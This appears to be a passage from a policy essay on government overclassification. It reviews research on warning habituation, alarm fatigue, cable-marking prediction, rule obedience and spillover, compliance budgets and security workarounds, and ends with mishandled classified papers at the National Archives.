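Researchers have measured the response to overused signals more directly in computing and medicine. Part of the problem is habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often one meets it. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a 2021 review, cites an experiment in which people's attention to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Some of that fall is harmless, since people don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they remember. But the review also cites brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply once people had seen a warning twice.

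*When information security depends on font size* cites research finding that habituation can spread to warnings people have never seen before if they look like familiar notifications. If the same is true of secrecy markings, people would pay less attention to an important one because it looks like the rest. Habituation also doesn't require any of the warnings to be wrong, so an office with 10,000 properly classified documents might get used to the stamp as quickly as one with 10,000 trivial ones.

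Hospital staff also deal with alarms that are mostly useless. In adult intensive care, monitors and other devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80 percent need no action, according to studies cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Staff learn this, and some stop responding.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) examined how staff responded to 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months, and included interviews with 20 staff. About 85 percent were technical alarms, which go off when a monitor can't get a reading, for example because an electrode has come loose. One nurse compared the result to the boy who cried wolf. Yet staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds, against 132 seconds for less severe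 ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than one second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones.

This looks like very successful triage, but the delays differ less as a share of the usual response time, at about 7 and 16 percent. The equipment also explains some of the gap, because a less severe alarm stops by itself if the patient recovers, while someone must walk to the bedside to confirm a severe one. More importantly, the monitors make a different sound for each level of severity, so the nurses were using a graded label that still meant something. The equivalent in a secrecy regime would be a Top Secret stamp that officials kept for papers that deserved it. Officials' private triage would probably go worse where every paper carries the same mark.

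Ignoring repeated warnings sometimes has bad results in hospitals too. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse said she would silence an alarm that had been sounding for days. Another described a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. The patient survived but did not recover well.

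These comparisons may overstate the problem for secrecy labels in one respect. A nurse finds out within seconds that an alarm was false, many times a day. An official who locks up a harmless Secret paper rarely gets proof that it was harmless, so he may keep trusting the label for much longer.

### How much real labels depend on content

If secrecy labels had lost all meaning, nobody could predict them from a document's contents. Souza, Connelly and colleagues tested this on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, which the officials who wrote them had marked Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified. The researchers trained algorithms on some of the cables, using the text and details such as the sender, recipient, subject line and keywords, and then used the algorithms to predict the markings on the others.

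The algorithms found 90 percent of the classified cables with fewer than 11 percent false positives. Using only the sender and recipient, they found 95 percent of the cables marked above Unclassified, but a third of the cables they picked out were false positives. The labels followed a pattern, with officials consistently giving higher classifications to cables about military matters and international negotiations. They marked about 15 percent of cables about the Middle East as Secret, compared with about 2 percent of those about Latin America.

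This is good evidence against total dilution, but consistent marking can still be excessive. If officials had stamped every cable from Cairo Secret, including those about hotel bookings, the algorithms would have predicted the stamp perfectly. The study compared the algorithms' guesses with officials' decisions, which were sometimes plainly wrong. The researchers consulted people with clearances, who thought that many of the unclassified cables would have been highly sensitive at the time. One such cable reported what a confidential informant had told American diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

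The results also strengthen the case for private triage. If a program that mostly counts words can guess the label, an experienced diplomat could presumably guess it without looking at the stamp. But if he can guess it from the address and the subject line, the stamp gives him little new information.

The executive orders defined Secret and Confidential, however vaguely, but not Limited Official Use, a forerunner of the labels now used on controlled unclassified information. The researchers tried many features and several kinds of algorithm but could not reliably distinguish cables with this marking from the others, and their results improved notably when they left those cables out. A reader in 1975 could have learned very little from seeing the marking on a cable.

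The cable collection includes no Top Secret material, and the researchers could not read the 410,539 cables that the archives still withheld. A more serious limitation is that they could not test whether two officials would mark the same cable the same way. Souza and colleagues wrote that, after 75 years of official secrets, they had yet to see a single controlled experiment on this.

### Why a secret label still impresses people

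Other experiments seem to contradict dilution, because they found that people give more weight to information when they think it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three of them. The proposed heuristic, or rule of thumb, is to take secrecy as a sign of quality when the quality of information is hard to judge.

A New Yorker article, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), reports results from two of the experiments. In one, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers deciding whether to support foreign politicians. They read one good and one bad fact about each politician, and the researchers told them that one of the two had been classified. Average support, on a scale of one to five, was 3.01 when the good fact had been classified and 2.53 when the bad one had. In the other experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers about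 a sale of military aircraft. Students who thought the National Security Council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11, while those who thought it had always been public rated it 6.89.

In one experiment, people read a real 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had once been secret thought it was more accurate and useful, and that the officials who relied on it had acted more wisely, according to the researchers' account quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013).

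These were small samples of outsiders, most of whom had presumably never handled a classified paper. They compared a secret document with a public one, so the label still distinguished the two, as it does under a narrow rule. They did not have to find the important paper among a thousand secret ones. They also judged whether information was good, not whether releasing it would do harm. A person can be impressed by the word "Secret" and still not know which Secret papers most need protection.

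The secrecy heuristic probably makes dilution worse. Some CIA analysts interviewed in 1976 for the agency's study said their offices generally published at the highest classification level, partly because it gave a report greater status. One office routinely put some codeword material into a report so that a special press would print it the same day. If readers pay more attention to highly classified papers, writers have a reason to classify their papers highly, and they will keep doing so until the label no longer distinguishes anyone's work.

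### When harmless pieces add up to a secret

Defenders of broad marking argue that harmless facts can together reveal a secret. The executive order on classification already allows for this, and in the Pentagon Papers case the Defense Department told the court that it sometimes had to classify a document with no classified parts. The CIA study accepts this argument when the arrangement itself reveals something damaging, but calls it often specious, especially for lists of unclassified items.

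The worked example supports the mosaic argument. Suppose an adversary needs five documents, each harmless on its own, to work out a secret. Under the narrow rule, officials mark none of them, and he can get all five. Under the broad rule, staff protect each document with a probability of 10 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that they protect at least one, which is enough to keep the secret. Weak protection of many documents therefore works much better for mosaics than for secrets contained in a single document.

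However, this result depends on the adversary needing every piece. If any three of the five are enough, the staff must protect at least three to stop him, and they have less than a 1 percent chance of doing so under the broad rule. Real mosaics are often like this because several documents repeat the same fact.

The argument could also justify marking almost any document, since the office's 10,000 documents make nearly 50 million pairs and an official with some imagination could find a worrying combination for almost any one of them. It's better for someone who understands the danger to mark the compilation, or the one piece an adversary needs. That takes expertise, and agencies will sometimes miss the key piece. But broad marking takes expertise too, since staff still have to decide which documents to guard carefully.

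### Marking as insurance

The other defence of marking too much is that stamping a document takes a few seconds, while failing to stamp one that needed it could get an agent killed. The CIA author called this the "play-it-safe" mentality and found little sign that anyone had followed the official guidance to choose the less restrictive marking when in doubt.

Stamping a document takes little effort, but it uses up attention that other documents need. In the worked example, the broad rule covers the 25 real secrets that officials missed under the narrow rule, and staff protect an average of 2.5 of them. But staff protected all of the other 475 under the narrow rule, and under the broad rule they protect an average of only 47.5. The broad rule would be better only if each missed document mattered more than 171 times as much as each of the others, which is unlikely because the most dangerous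 documents are usually the easiest to recognise.

The insurance argument is much stronger if protection mostly doesn't depend on attention. A locked building or a separate computer network protects everything inside it, whether or not anyone looks after a particular file. Suppose the office keeps all its marked documents on such a network, and the 25 it failed to mark under the narrow rule sit in the open. The broad rule is then better if the network by itself keeps safe more than about 94 percent of the documents that nobody handles with care. That may be achievable against outsiders, but it is much harder against people who already have access to the network.

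When an official marks one more paper secret as a precaution, the burden falls on everyone who has to find the real secrets in a slightly larger pile, and on staff who have more rules to follow. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief adviser on privacy, made a similar point in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. He argued that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is best for society, because they face no market pressure.

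Classifying documents as a precaution makes most sense where failing to protect a single secret could be catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons. The CIA study calls the born-secret rule for nuclear data "perhaps the most successful security program in the government". Its writer had an interest in saying so, since he wanted Congress to pass a similar law to protect intelligence sources. If he was right, one reason may be that the nuclear label covers a single subject, so readers know what kind of danger it refers to even when officials apply it to a great many documents.

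## Whether people obey rules they think unreasonable

Overclassification dilutes protection even when insiders respect the rules. The Coolidge Committee also claimed that it makes insiders lose respect for the rules and stop obeying them, but offered little support beyond a comparison with Prohibition. An officer might become careless only with papers he thinks should not be classified, or with all classified papers, including those that matter. Researchers have studied both kinds of disobedience, though with ordinary laws rather than secrecy rules. The evidence that people break rules they disagree with is much stronger than the evidence that this disobedience spreads to other rules.

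### Fear of punishment and belief in the rules

In the economists' version of deterrence theory, a person breaks a rule when the benefit is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, whatever he thinks of the rule. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that this approach is costly and does little to make people comply. He wanted authorities to appeal to people's values instead, so that people obey because they think they should.

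On either account, people will break a rule more often if it covers too much. Suppose inspectors can check 500 documents a year. If an office has 1,000 marked documents, an employee who mislays one has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. If it has 10,000, the chance is 5 percent. Under deterrence theory, employees will take less care with every document, and the agency can solve the problem by hiring ten times as many inspectors. If Tyler is right, the extra inspectors would not restore employees' belief that the rules deserve to be obeyed.

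However, Tyler's account is less helpful to the official reviewers than it looks. In his work, legitimacy leads people to obey rules they disagree with. His questionnaire includes an item on whether people ought to obey even laws they believe are wrong. An employee who agrees that they should may put up with many classification markings he thinks are silly. Overclassification would make him less obedient only if it weakened his belief in the authority that imposes them, and disagreeing with some of that authority's decisions may not be enough to do that.

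*Integrating theories of law obedience* (Waubert de Puiseau, Glöckner and Towfigh, 2019) summarises the evidence that deterrence and legitimacy lead people to obey the law. In an earlier analysis of 40 deterrence studies, the likelihood of getting caught had a correlation of -0.33 with breaking the law, while the severity of punishment had almost none (-0.03). This suggests that the Wright Commission's proposal of five years in prison for disclosing secrets would do little to deter disclosures unless investigators also got better at finding the culprits. The classic evidence for legitimacy is Tyler's survey of 1,575 Chicago residents (1990). Legitimacy had a correlation of 0.22 with how well people said they obeyed minor laws, so it accounted for about 5 percent of the differences between them. The effect shrank by 70 percent once Tyler took account of the risk of getting caught and other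 factors.

Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues also ran two experiments in Germany, one with 84 people, mostly students, and one with 412 members of the public. Participants imagined themselves in six situations, such as boarding a train without a ticket or claiming insurance money for a stolen laptop that was already broken. They rated how likely they were to break the law and estimated their chance of getting caught and the fine. The researchers measured legitimacy with Tyler's questionnaire and self-control with a separate questionnaire.

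All of these factors predicted lawbreaking, with small to medium effects that changed little when the researchers controlled for the other factors. Legitimacy mattered about as much whether or not people thought they would probably get caught, so an agency that loses its employees' respect could presumably compensate in part with better detection. People were slightly less willing to break the law when they stood to gain more money, contrary to a simple cost-benefit calculation.

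In all six situations, the strongest single predictor was how serious the person thought the offence was. If this is also true of secrecy, an insider's opinion of a particular document will affect how he treats it more than his opinion of the classification system does. An insider who despises the system could still protect a war plan because he thinks leaking it would be a serious offence.

### Breaking the unreasonable rule itself

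*The Disutility of Injustice* (Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig, 2010) describes a small telephone survey, reported by Herbert Jacob in 1980, that asked 176 people in Evanston, Illinois, about speeding, marijuana and shoplifting. Of those who thought the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit was right, 62 percent said they kept to it, compared with about 10 percent of those who thought it was wrong. Of those who thought the marijuana ban was just, 85 percent said they obeyed it, compared with 36 percent of those who did not.

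These differences are very large, but part of them probably comes from people who like driving fast and have persuaded themselves that the limit is foolish. Jacob could not tell how much. Still, it would be surprising if people's opinion of the limit had no effect on how they drove. Jacob found no such difference for shoplifting, and three-quarters of the people he asked thought the laws against it were right. Evidently, contempt for the speed limit went along with a lot of speeding even though most people in the town still supported the laws against stealing.

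The reviewers' argument needs more than this, because it depends on disrespect spreading from trivial secrets to core ones.

### Whether disrespect spreads

Nadler's *Flouting the Law* (2005) reports three experiments testing whether an unjust law makes people more willing to break other laws. Judges and legal scholars had long assumed that it does, but she could find no experiment on the idea, which she called the Flouting Thesis.

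In the first experiment, 98 undergraduates read six newspaper stories of about 500 words each, supposedly to rate the journalism. Three of the stories were about laws on seizing property, taxing the middle class and letting landlords search tenants' flats. Half of the students read versions that stressed the laws' benefits, and the other half read versions that stressed the harm to civil liberties or taxpayers. A different experimenter then presented what seemed to be an unrelated study and asked how likely the students were to do eight illegal things, including parking illegally, copying software and eating something in a grocery shop without paying.

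Students who had read about unjust laws said they were more likely to break the law than the comparison group did. The difference was modest, at 0.41 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about unjust laws would report being more likely to break the law about 61 percent of the time. When the offenses were tested separately, only software copying showed a significant difference, and the two groups gave about the same answers on tax evasion.

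The experiment had no group that read nothing about laws, so the favourable stories might have made people more obedient. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because students in a pilot test rated the supposedly just laws as neutral, with an average of 5 out of 9 for justice.

Nadler used mock juries in her other two experiments to get closer to real disobedience. Participants learned about David Cash, an 18-year-old who had walked away while his friend attacked a seven-year-old girl, whom the friend then killed. Some read a made-up follow-up story in which Cash got a year in prison, and others read one in which he went unpunished. Participants then judged a homeless man who had stolen a shopping cart and who, because of his record, faced life in prison without parole if convicted. He was plainly guilty and the judge told them to follow the law, so a juror who voted not guilty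 was refusing to apply it.

She tried this with 228 students, then asked 78 others for a verdict without mentioning Cash. She repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, whose average age was 37. The table gives the percentage who voted not guilty.

| Group | Read that Cash went free | Read nothing about Cash | Read that Cash went to prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, women | 46 | 42 | 32 |
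| Students, men | 38 | 38 | 57 |
| All students | 43 | 40 | 41 |
| Online adults | 39 | 24 | 16 |

Among the students, the story made no difference overall. Nadler then analyzed men and women separately and found that they had reacted in opposite ways. She suggested that men who saw the legal system punish a crime against a girl might have felt freer to bend the rules afterwards. This is possible, but she proposed it after seeing the result, and researchers who split a failed experiment into enough groups will usually find a pattern. The student experiment is best counted as a failure to find the effect.

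The online experiment did find the effect, for both sexes, and the gap was large, at 39 against 16 percent. Neither group differed reliably from the people who had read nothing, so the adults' disobedience may have risen after the bad outcome, fallen after the good one, or both. The votes are also hard to interpret. Robinson and colleagues noticed that the adults who read that Cash went free also rated the homeless man as less guilty, and suggested that the story had changed their idea of what counts as a crime. Simple comparison could also have affected the votes. If a man can abandon a child to her killer and walk free, life in prison for taking a shopping cart looks even more outrageous, and a juror could think so without losing any respect for the law in general.

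Robinson and colleagues ran their own version with criminal sentences. They asked 59 people how willing they were to help the authorities and to correct their own mistakes, for instance by going back to a petrol station after driving off without paying. The participants then read seven real cases, five with sentences far harsher than most people thought right and two in which an apparently serious offender got no punishment. They answered the same questions again as if they lived under the legal system that had produced those results. On a nine-point scale, willingness to go back to the petrol station fell from 7.05 to 5.69, and willingness to hand in a gun found in an alley fell from 6.66 to 5.56.

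People who answer the same question twice may guess that the researchers want a different answer. Robinson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 207 new people, who each answered only once, after reading about cases that had been judged either badly or reasonably well. Those who read about the badly judged cases gave significantly less cooperative answers to six of the eight questions. On the petrol station question, for example, their average was 5.63, compared with 6.63 for the other group.

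This supports Nadler's newspaper experiment, but participants in both studies described imagined conduct, and Robinson's were also imagining a whole legal system. Robinson and colleagues also admit that fear could explain part of the result. Someone who has just read about absurdly harsh sentences may stay away from the petrol station because he expects the police to treat him badly. A security office with a reputation for arbitrary punishment might likewise struggle to get staff to report a lost document, even if they fully accepted the need for secrecy.

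They also analysed an existing national telephone survey about the courts, from 2000. Among 141 people who had recently been jurors or witnesses, or lived with one, those who thought the local courts handled criminal cases well were more willing to use the courts again (a correlation of 0.28). These answers draw on real experience rather than an imagined country, but choosing to go to court is very different from obeying a rule.

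Robinson and colleagues think the law's reputation matters mainly in borderline cases, and they expect even extreme disillusionment to have little effect on conduct that everyone already knows is wrong. If the same is true of secrecy, needless classification would make insiders careless with documents of doubtful importance, while the most obvious core secrets would stay fairly safe. The dangerous cases would be core secrets that look harmless, because the insider has only the label to go on.

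### Stolen pens and reported coin tosses

People don't always do what they say they will, so the few experiments that measured behaviour deserve extra attention. In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) asked 137 undergraduates for their views on abortion and later had them read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion. Each student filled in the forms with a borrowed pen, which the researchers had numbered in ink visible only under ultraviolet light.

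When the jury convicted the doctor, 25 percent of the students with strong moral convictions in favour of legal abortion kept the pen, compared with 4 percent of those without strong convictions. When the jury acquitted him, none of the students with strong convictions kept it, compared with 15 percent of those without. The researchers dropped the 20 students with strong convictions against abortion because there were too few to compare.

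The percentages are based on small numbers of students. After the guilty verdict, 3 of the 12 students with strong convictions took a pen, compared with 1 of the 28 without. After the acquittal, none of the 28 with strong convictions did, compared with 7 of the 47 without. Only 11 pens went missing, and students without strong convictions took eight of them. For the guilty verdict alone, a test suited to such small counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for the overall pattern is somewhat stronger, because the two verdicts had opposite effects.

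In a second experiment, 108 people wrote about an immoral act by someone else, a frustrating task or a typical Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would earn them more money. Tails was reported by 76 percent of the immoral-act group, 63 percent of the frustration group and 60.5 percent of the Tuesday group. If half of the coins in each group landed on heads, about half of the people who got heads in the immoral-act group lied, compared with about a fifth in the Tuesday group. But Mullen and Nadler compared each group only with the 50 percent expected from honest reports, not with the other groups, and differences of this size between groups of a few dozen people could easily be due to chance.

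Even taken at face value, these results pose a problem for the argument about secrecy. In the abortion experiment, students without strong convictions thought a conviction less fair than an acquittal, but they took fewer pens after it. Students took more pens only when the verdict offended their moral beliefs. Needlessly stamping a hotel booking Secret offends almost nobody's moral beliefs, but using the stamp to hide a crime might. If Mullen and Nadler are right, respect for secrecy depends much less on how many harmless documents officials classify than on whether insiders catch them classifying something shameful.

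The trial procedures also made no detectable difference to how many pens went missing, even when the judge had stopped the defendant from making a closing statement. Tyler holds that fair procedures make people accept decisions they dislike, so he would have expected a difference. But so few pens went missing that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Disobedience can also spread when people see others break rules. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, showed participants how one earlier participant had behaved in a game that paid people according to the dice number they reported. Seeing a cheat instead of an honest player increased cheating in the same game by 20.6 percentage points. Rule-breaking also rose by 19.7 points in a different game that required participants to say truthfully which side of a picture had more dots. It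 rose by only 6 points, which could have been chance, in a game about waiting at virtual red lights, which people considered much less similar to the dice game.

But when participants played the dice game themselves before the traffic game, the bad example did spread to the traffic lights. It did not spread when the computer reported their dice number for them, so that they couldn't cheat. People seem to break a quite different rule more easily once they have broken the first one themselves.

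The same researchers hired workers to catalogue books in a university library. Some first collected information from newspaper articles about celebrities who had evaded tax. These workers were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely to steal a pen, but they catalogued as many books as the others. People had rated stealing at work as more similar to tax evasion than slacking off was.

This evidence supports the Coolidge Committee better than anything about unjust verdicts does. A broad secrecy rule gives employees many chances to see colleagues break it over trivial papers, and to do so themselves. Trivial and vital papers have the same stamp and go into the same safe, so leaving either on a desk overnight may feel like much the same offence. An agency could keep small breaches from leading to serious ones by making the small ones impossible, as the computer did with the dice, or by dropping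 the trivial rules. But an insider might see a time card and an agent's name as no more alike than dice and traffic lights.

### From students to people with clearances

Soldiers and law enforcement officers resemble cleared staff more closely, since they also work under detailed rules in organisations that screen and train them. Tyler, Callahan and Frost, in *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, found that both groups followed the rules more when they thought the organisation's authorities were legitimate, and also when they thought the rules were morally right. This makes it hard to argue that disciplined people simply do as they are told. The study doesn't establish what causes what, since people who get into trouble for breaking rules may come to think badly of those who enforce them. Rules on the use of force also have a moral weight that rules about locking cabinets don't.

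Loyalty may also keep soldiers obedient whatever they think of a rule. The United States trains foreign forces to respect human rights and to obey civilian authorities. *Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce 2022) found, in a survey experiment with the Armed Forces of Liberia, that when these two norms conflict, soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and its shared goals first. An intelligence officer might likewise protect a secret he finds silly to avoid letting his colleagues down. But the same loyalty could lead him to ignore the rules if his whole office does.

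The other studies are further removed from the situation of cleared staff. Most of their participants were students or members of the public, who had not been vetted or signed a secrecy agreement and would not lose a career for taking a pen. These differences probably make cleared staff less likely to drift into disobedience. Cleared staff also meet a milder fault, since the nuisance of a wrongly marked memo is much less serious than the injustice of a life sentence for stealing a shopping cart.

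Other differences suggest that the experiments could underestimate the effect. Nadler's students spent less than 35 minutes on their newspaper stories, while an analyst may handle needless secrets every day for twenty years, though he may stop noticing them. Nadler also tested whether disrespect for a law on property seizures spreads to software copying. The reviewers' argument requires only that it spread from some secrets to others, which are much more alike.

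Even a small average effect could matter, because serious breaches come from a few unusual people. Suppose, for illustration, that willingness to break rules follows a bell curve and that only people more than three standard deviations above the average would betray a core secret. That is about 1.3 people in 1,000. If everyone's willingness rose by the 0.41 standard deviations that Nadler found, it would be about 4.8 in 1,000, more than three times as many. This assumes that people at the extreme shift as much as everyone else, which nobody has tested. Their motives, such as money or ideology, may have nothing to do with overclassification.

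Overall, the evidence makes it likely that insiders take less care with documents they think should not have been classified. It is plausible, but far from established, that some of this carelessness spreads to documents they would otherwise have protected, especially those whose importance is hard to see.

A randomised trial inside an agency could settle much of the question. The agency would cut needless classification in randomly chosen offices a year before the rest. Some of the other offices would keep the broad rules but get extra security staff, so that researchers could tell whether any improvement came from greater respect for the rules or from a lighter workload. Before and after the change, the researchers would survey employees anonymously about whether they thought the rules were justified, and would plant convincing fake core secrets and record whether people locked them up.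 Detecting an effect half the size of Nadler's would take about 400 people in each group, and more if colleagues in the same office tend to behave alike.

No such study of cleared employees seems to have been published. A cheaper version would compare employees' opinions of the rules with their records of security violations, though a recent reprimand could itself worsen an employee's opinion of the rules. Even the full trial would mostly measure careless violations, because deliberate leaks are too rare for one agency to compare between offices in a single year.

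## Careless handling and workarounds

Insiders can be careless with secrets without losing respect for the rules. An analyst may agree that a paper is secret and know why it matters, but still email it to his home account because the approved route takes an hour he doesn't have. Breaking a security rule to get a job done, without wanting to disclose anything, is a workaround. If many insiders do this, broad secrecy rules weaken protection simply by creating too much work.

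### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of a rule against its benefit to themselves and the company. The researchers concluded that people have a limited budget of effort for security and comply less once they have used it up. They argued that a company should manage this budget as it manages money, and use it for the rules that matter most.

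The burden of security measures as employees perceive it matters most, and it may differ from what a manager would measure. It adds up over a day's tasks. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse lists the effort of remembering and typing, the delay, and the annoyance of starting again after a failure. Her examples include people who spent 30 minutes a day logging in. Some staff used mouse-jigglers or toy dipping birds to stop their screens from locking.

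Suppose an analyst will put up with 30 minutes of security work a day. He handles eight ordinary Secret papers, which take two minutes each to log and lock up, and one core secret, which takes ten minutes because it must go back to a vault down the corridor. That comes to 26 minutes, so he follows every rule. Then his agency starts marking ten more papers a day Secret, all of them harmless, and following every rule would take 46 minutes. To get back to 30, he can skip logging and locking up eight ordinary papers, or leave the core secret in his desk drawer and skip only three.

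Agencies attach the most laborious rules to the most sensitive papers, so an analyst who wants to save the most time will skip the vault first, though one who cares most about importance will still use it. Laborious rules could therefore endanger core secrets even when the people handling them can tell core secrets from trivia.

This depends on whether the rules draw on one shared budget. Employees might judge each rule separately and reject those that take more effort than they are worth. Cormac Herley has argued that rejecting security advice can be economically rational, according to *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020). An analyst who thinks this way would neglect the ten new papers but keep walking to the vault. Seventeen interviews cannot show which account is right.

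### Unofficial security

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 53 said that security measures had blocked their work, and 43 described getting round them. One asked outside contacts to change a file's extension so that the company's filter would let it through. Thirteen described staff using colleagues' accounts, in one case because a new team member had waited about four months for his own.

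The researchers call these workarounds shadow security, because the people who invent them are still trying to be secure. Thirty-seven employees wrote down passwords they could not remember and tried to keep the paper safe. Employees who improvise can misjudge a danger even when they take it seriously. One copied files on to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards. He knew this wasn't perfect, but deleted files are often easy to recover, so he may have been less safe than he thought.

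The researchers interviewed volunteers after the company's head of information security encouraged staff to take part, so they probably heard from employees who cared more about security than most. People explaining their own breaches also have a reason to blame the rule. The interviews are good evidence that conscientious employees use workarounds, but they cannot show how many breaches a lighter rule would prevent.

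Some people respond to burdensome rules by doing less work. *The usability canary in the security coal mine* (2016) describes a study of a US government organisation where staff increasingly avoided services, or used them less, when logging in became too much trouble. The paper treats this as lost productivity, which need not put secrets at risk. But an intelligence analyst who stops opening a restricted database may miss a report he needs.

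People who impose security rules often have little reason to make them easier to follow. *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024) reports on interviews with managers who run security training. All of them knew that some policies were hard to follow, but they had few ideas for fixing them and did not see that as part of their job. Officials who overclassify have just as little reason to reduce the work they create for others.

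Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, concluded that "systematic over-classification *increases* data risk". They were designing secure computing facilities for academic research, in a project led from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and worried about "workaround breach", in which a well-meaning researcher copies a sensitive dataset to a personal device to make the work easier. If an institution puts harmless data under strict controls, researchers come to see the controls as obstacles, and some will avoid the secure facility altogether.

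They offered no measurements, and the claim may fit university researchers, who are unusually independent and good with computers, better than it fits a clerk in a ministry. Their remedy is more persuasive than a general call for less security. They proposed five tiers of control and wanted institutions to choose a tier for each stage of a project, because data that identifies patients at the start may be anonymous by the end. They also wanted small obstacles to careless copying. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that blocking a workaround without fixing the rule that prompted it breeds resentment, so the obstacles would probably work only where the approved route was already tolerable.

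*The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, written by a former American intelligence officer for The Bulwark, describes military examples from Baghdad. Maps of route names were classified, although every journalist knew the name of the city's deadliest road. Reports of firefights were Secret even when journalists had been riding in the vehicles. Strict rules govern how classified papers are carried, but soldiers kept them in their trouser pockets. Many of those papers were presumably harmless, but soldiers carried the sensitive ones the same way.

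### Breaking a rule because it costs too much

Interviewees may misreport their reasons, so experiments that vary only the cost of obeying a rule are a useful check. Engel (2021), in *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation*, paid 178 people, mostly students, the same small sum for each of up to 48 sliders they moved to the middle of a line on a computer screen. Participants then read a deliberately pointless rule telling them to move no more than a certain number. Nobody enforced it, and breaking it hurt no one. Each participant committed to a maximum number of sliders under each of five versions of the rule, knowing that one version might be picked at random for payment.

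The table shows what participants chose for the case in which all five other members of their group obeyed. The last column is the rule plus the average gap Engel reports between commitment and rule.

| Most sliders allowed | Earnings lost by obeying, out of 48 | Participants who obeyed | Average number of sliders committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7 | 66% | 37.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 62% | 33.5 |
| 23 | 25 | 57% | 29.4 |
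| 11 | 37 | 53% | 23.7 |
| 5 | 43 | 44% | 20.7 |

People broke the rule more often when it demanded more, as the burden account predicts. However, obeying the harshest rule cost six times as much as obeying the mildest, and compliance fell by only about a third. In a similar earlier experiment with 120 students, Desmet and Engel (2021, *People are conditional rule followers*) also found less compliance when the rule was stricter.

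The last column complicates the case against broad rules. The harshest rule had the most violators, but it still restrained people the most, because many violators went only part of the way. An agency that marks everything might likewise see more violations and still keep more papers locked away. But every slider was worth the same, while some secrets matter more than others. A broad secrecy rule does harm overall only if the extra violations affect core secrets often enough to outweigh the extra papers it protects.

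The experiment doesn't test whether burdens accumulate, since participants considered each version separately and at most one would count. A better test would vary the number of trivial rules people get before an important one, and see whether those with more trivial rules broke the important one more often.

Other experiments suggest that many people will follow a burdensome rule. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic version, participants lost money for every second they took to move a circle across a screen, and a rule told them to wait at a red light. Between 55 and 70 percent waited, although waiting cost them about half of their earnings, nobody was watching, and jumping the light harmed no one. Among people who first answered questions about how the rule affected their pay, 58 percent complied, compared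 with 70 percent of those who did not. People may therefore obey a costly rule partly because they haven't thought about the cost. Cleared staff have longer to think about the burden of their rules, but those rules also have a purpose.

### Telling the causes apart

When classified papers turn up where they shouldn't, burden from excessive breadth is only one possible explanation. The approved tools may be poor, the person may be too senior for anyone to stop, or nobody may be keeping track. These causes often combine, but each would leave somewhat different evidence:

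| Cause | Who would mishandle secrets | Which secrets | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive breadth | Staff at every level, most often where they handle the most marked papers | Mostly harmless ones | Marking fewer papers |
| Convenience | Staff whose approved tools are slow or missing | Whatever they need that day | Better tools |
| Rank | Senior people, even with good tools | Whatever they choose to share or keep | Penalties that reach the top |
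| Weak supervision | Anyone whose office doesn't check | A rough sample of all their papers | Inventories and checks |

### Papers in houses and libraries

In March 2023, the House Intelligence Committee (2023) questioned National Archives officials about the classified papers found at the homes of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Mike Pence. Jay Bosanko, the Archives' chief operating officer, had dealt with all three cases and many earlier ones. He said classified papers had long been going astray, usually because of how people move paper during the day rather than through "a lack of care or respect for classified".

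Bosanko was inferring other people's motives, but the process he described would lose papers whatever their attitudes. Archives staff are not present when a departing administration packs its last boxes, and they do not train White House staff to handle presidential records. The White House's own records office is very small and does not see everything. When a president loses an election, there is only from November to January to sort the papers. The Washington Examiner's *National Archives says presidents and lawmakers have mishandled classified documents for years* highlighted Bosanko's admission that the White House does not track individual documents, so it is hard to know what is missing.

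According to Newsday's *At least 80 calls to National Archives since 2010*, Bosanko said that every administration since Ronald Reagan's had mixed classified papers with unclassified ones. The list probably starts with Reagan because the Presidential Records Act first applied to his papers. The problem has recurred under presidents of both parties, so it is unlikely to come from their individual characters, and weak supervision is the best explanation.

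Broad classification contributes to careless handling by making supervision harder. The Archives stores 555,000 cubic feet of classified material, or roughly 1.4 billion pages at about 2,500 pages per cubic foot. It has 563 cleared staff and tracks boxes and folders, not individual documents. Nobody could inventory the collection page by page, and Bosanko said the Archives would not know if something went missing from a transfer.

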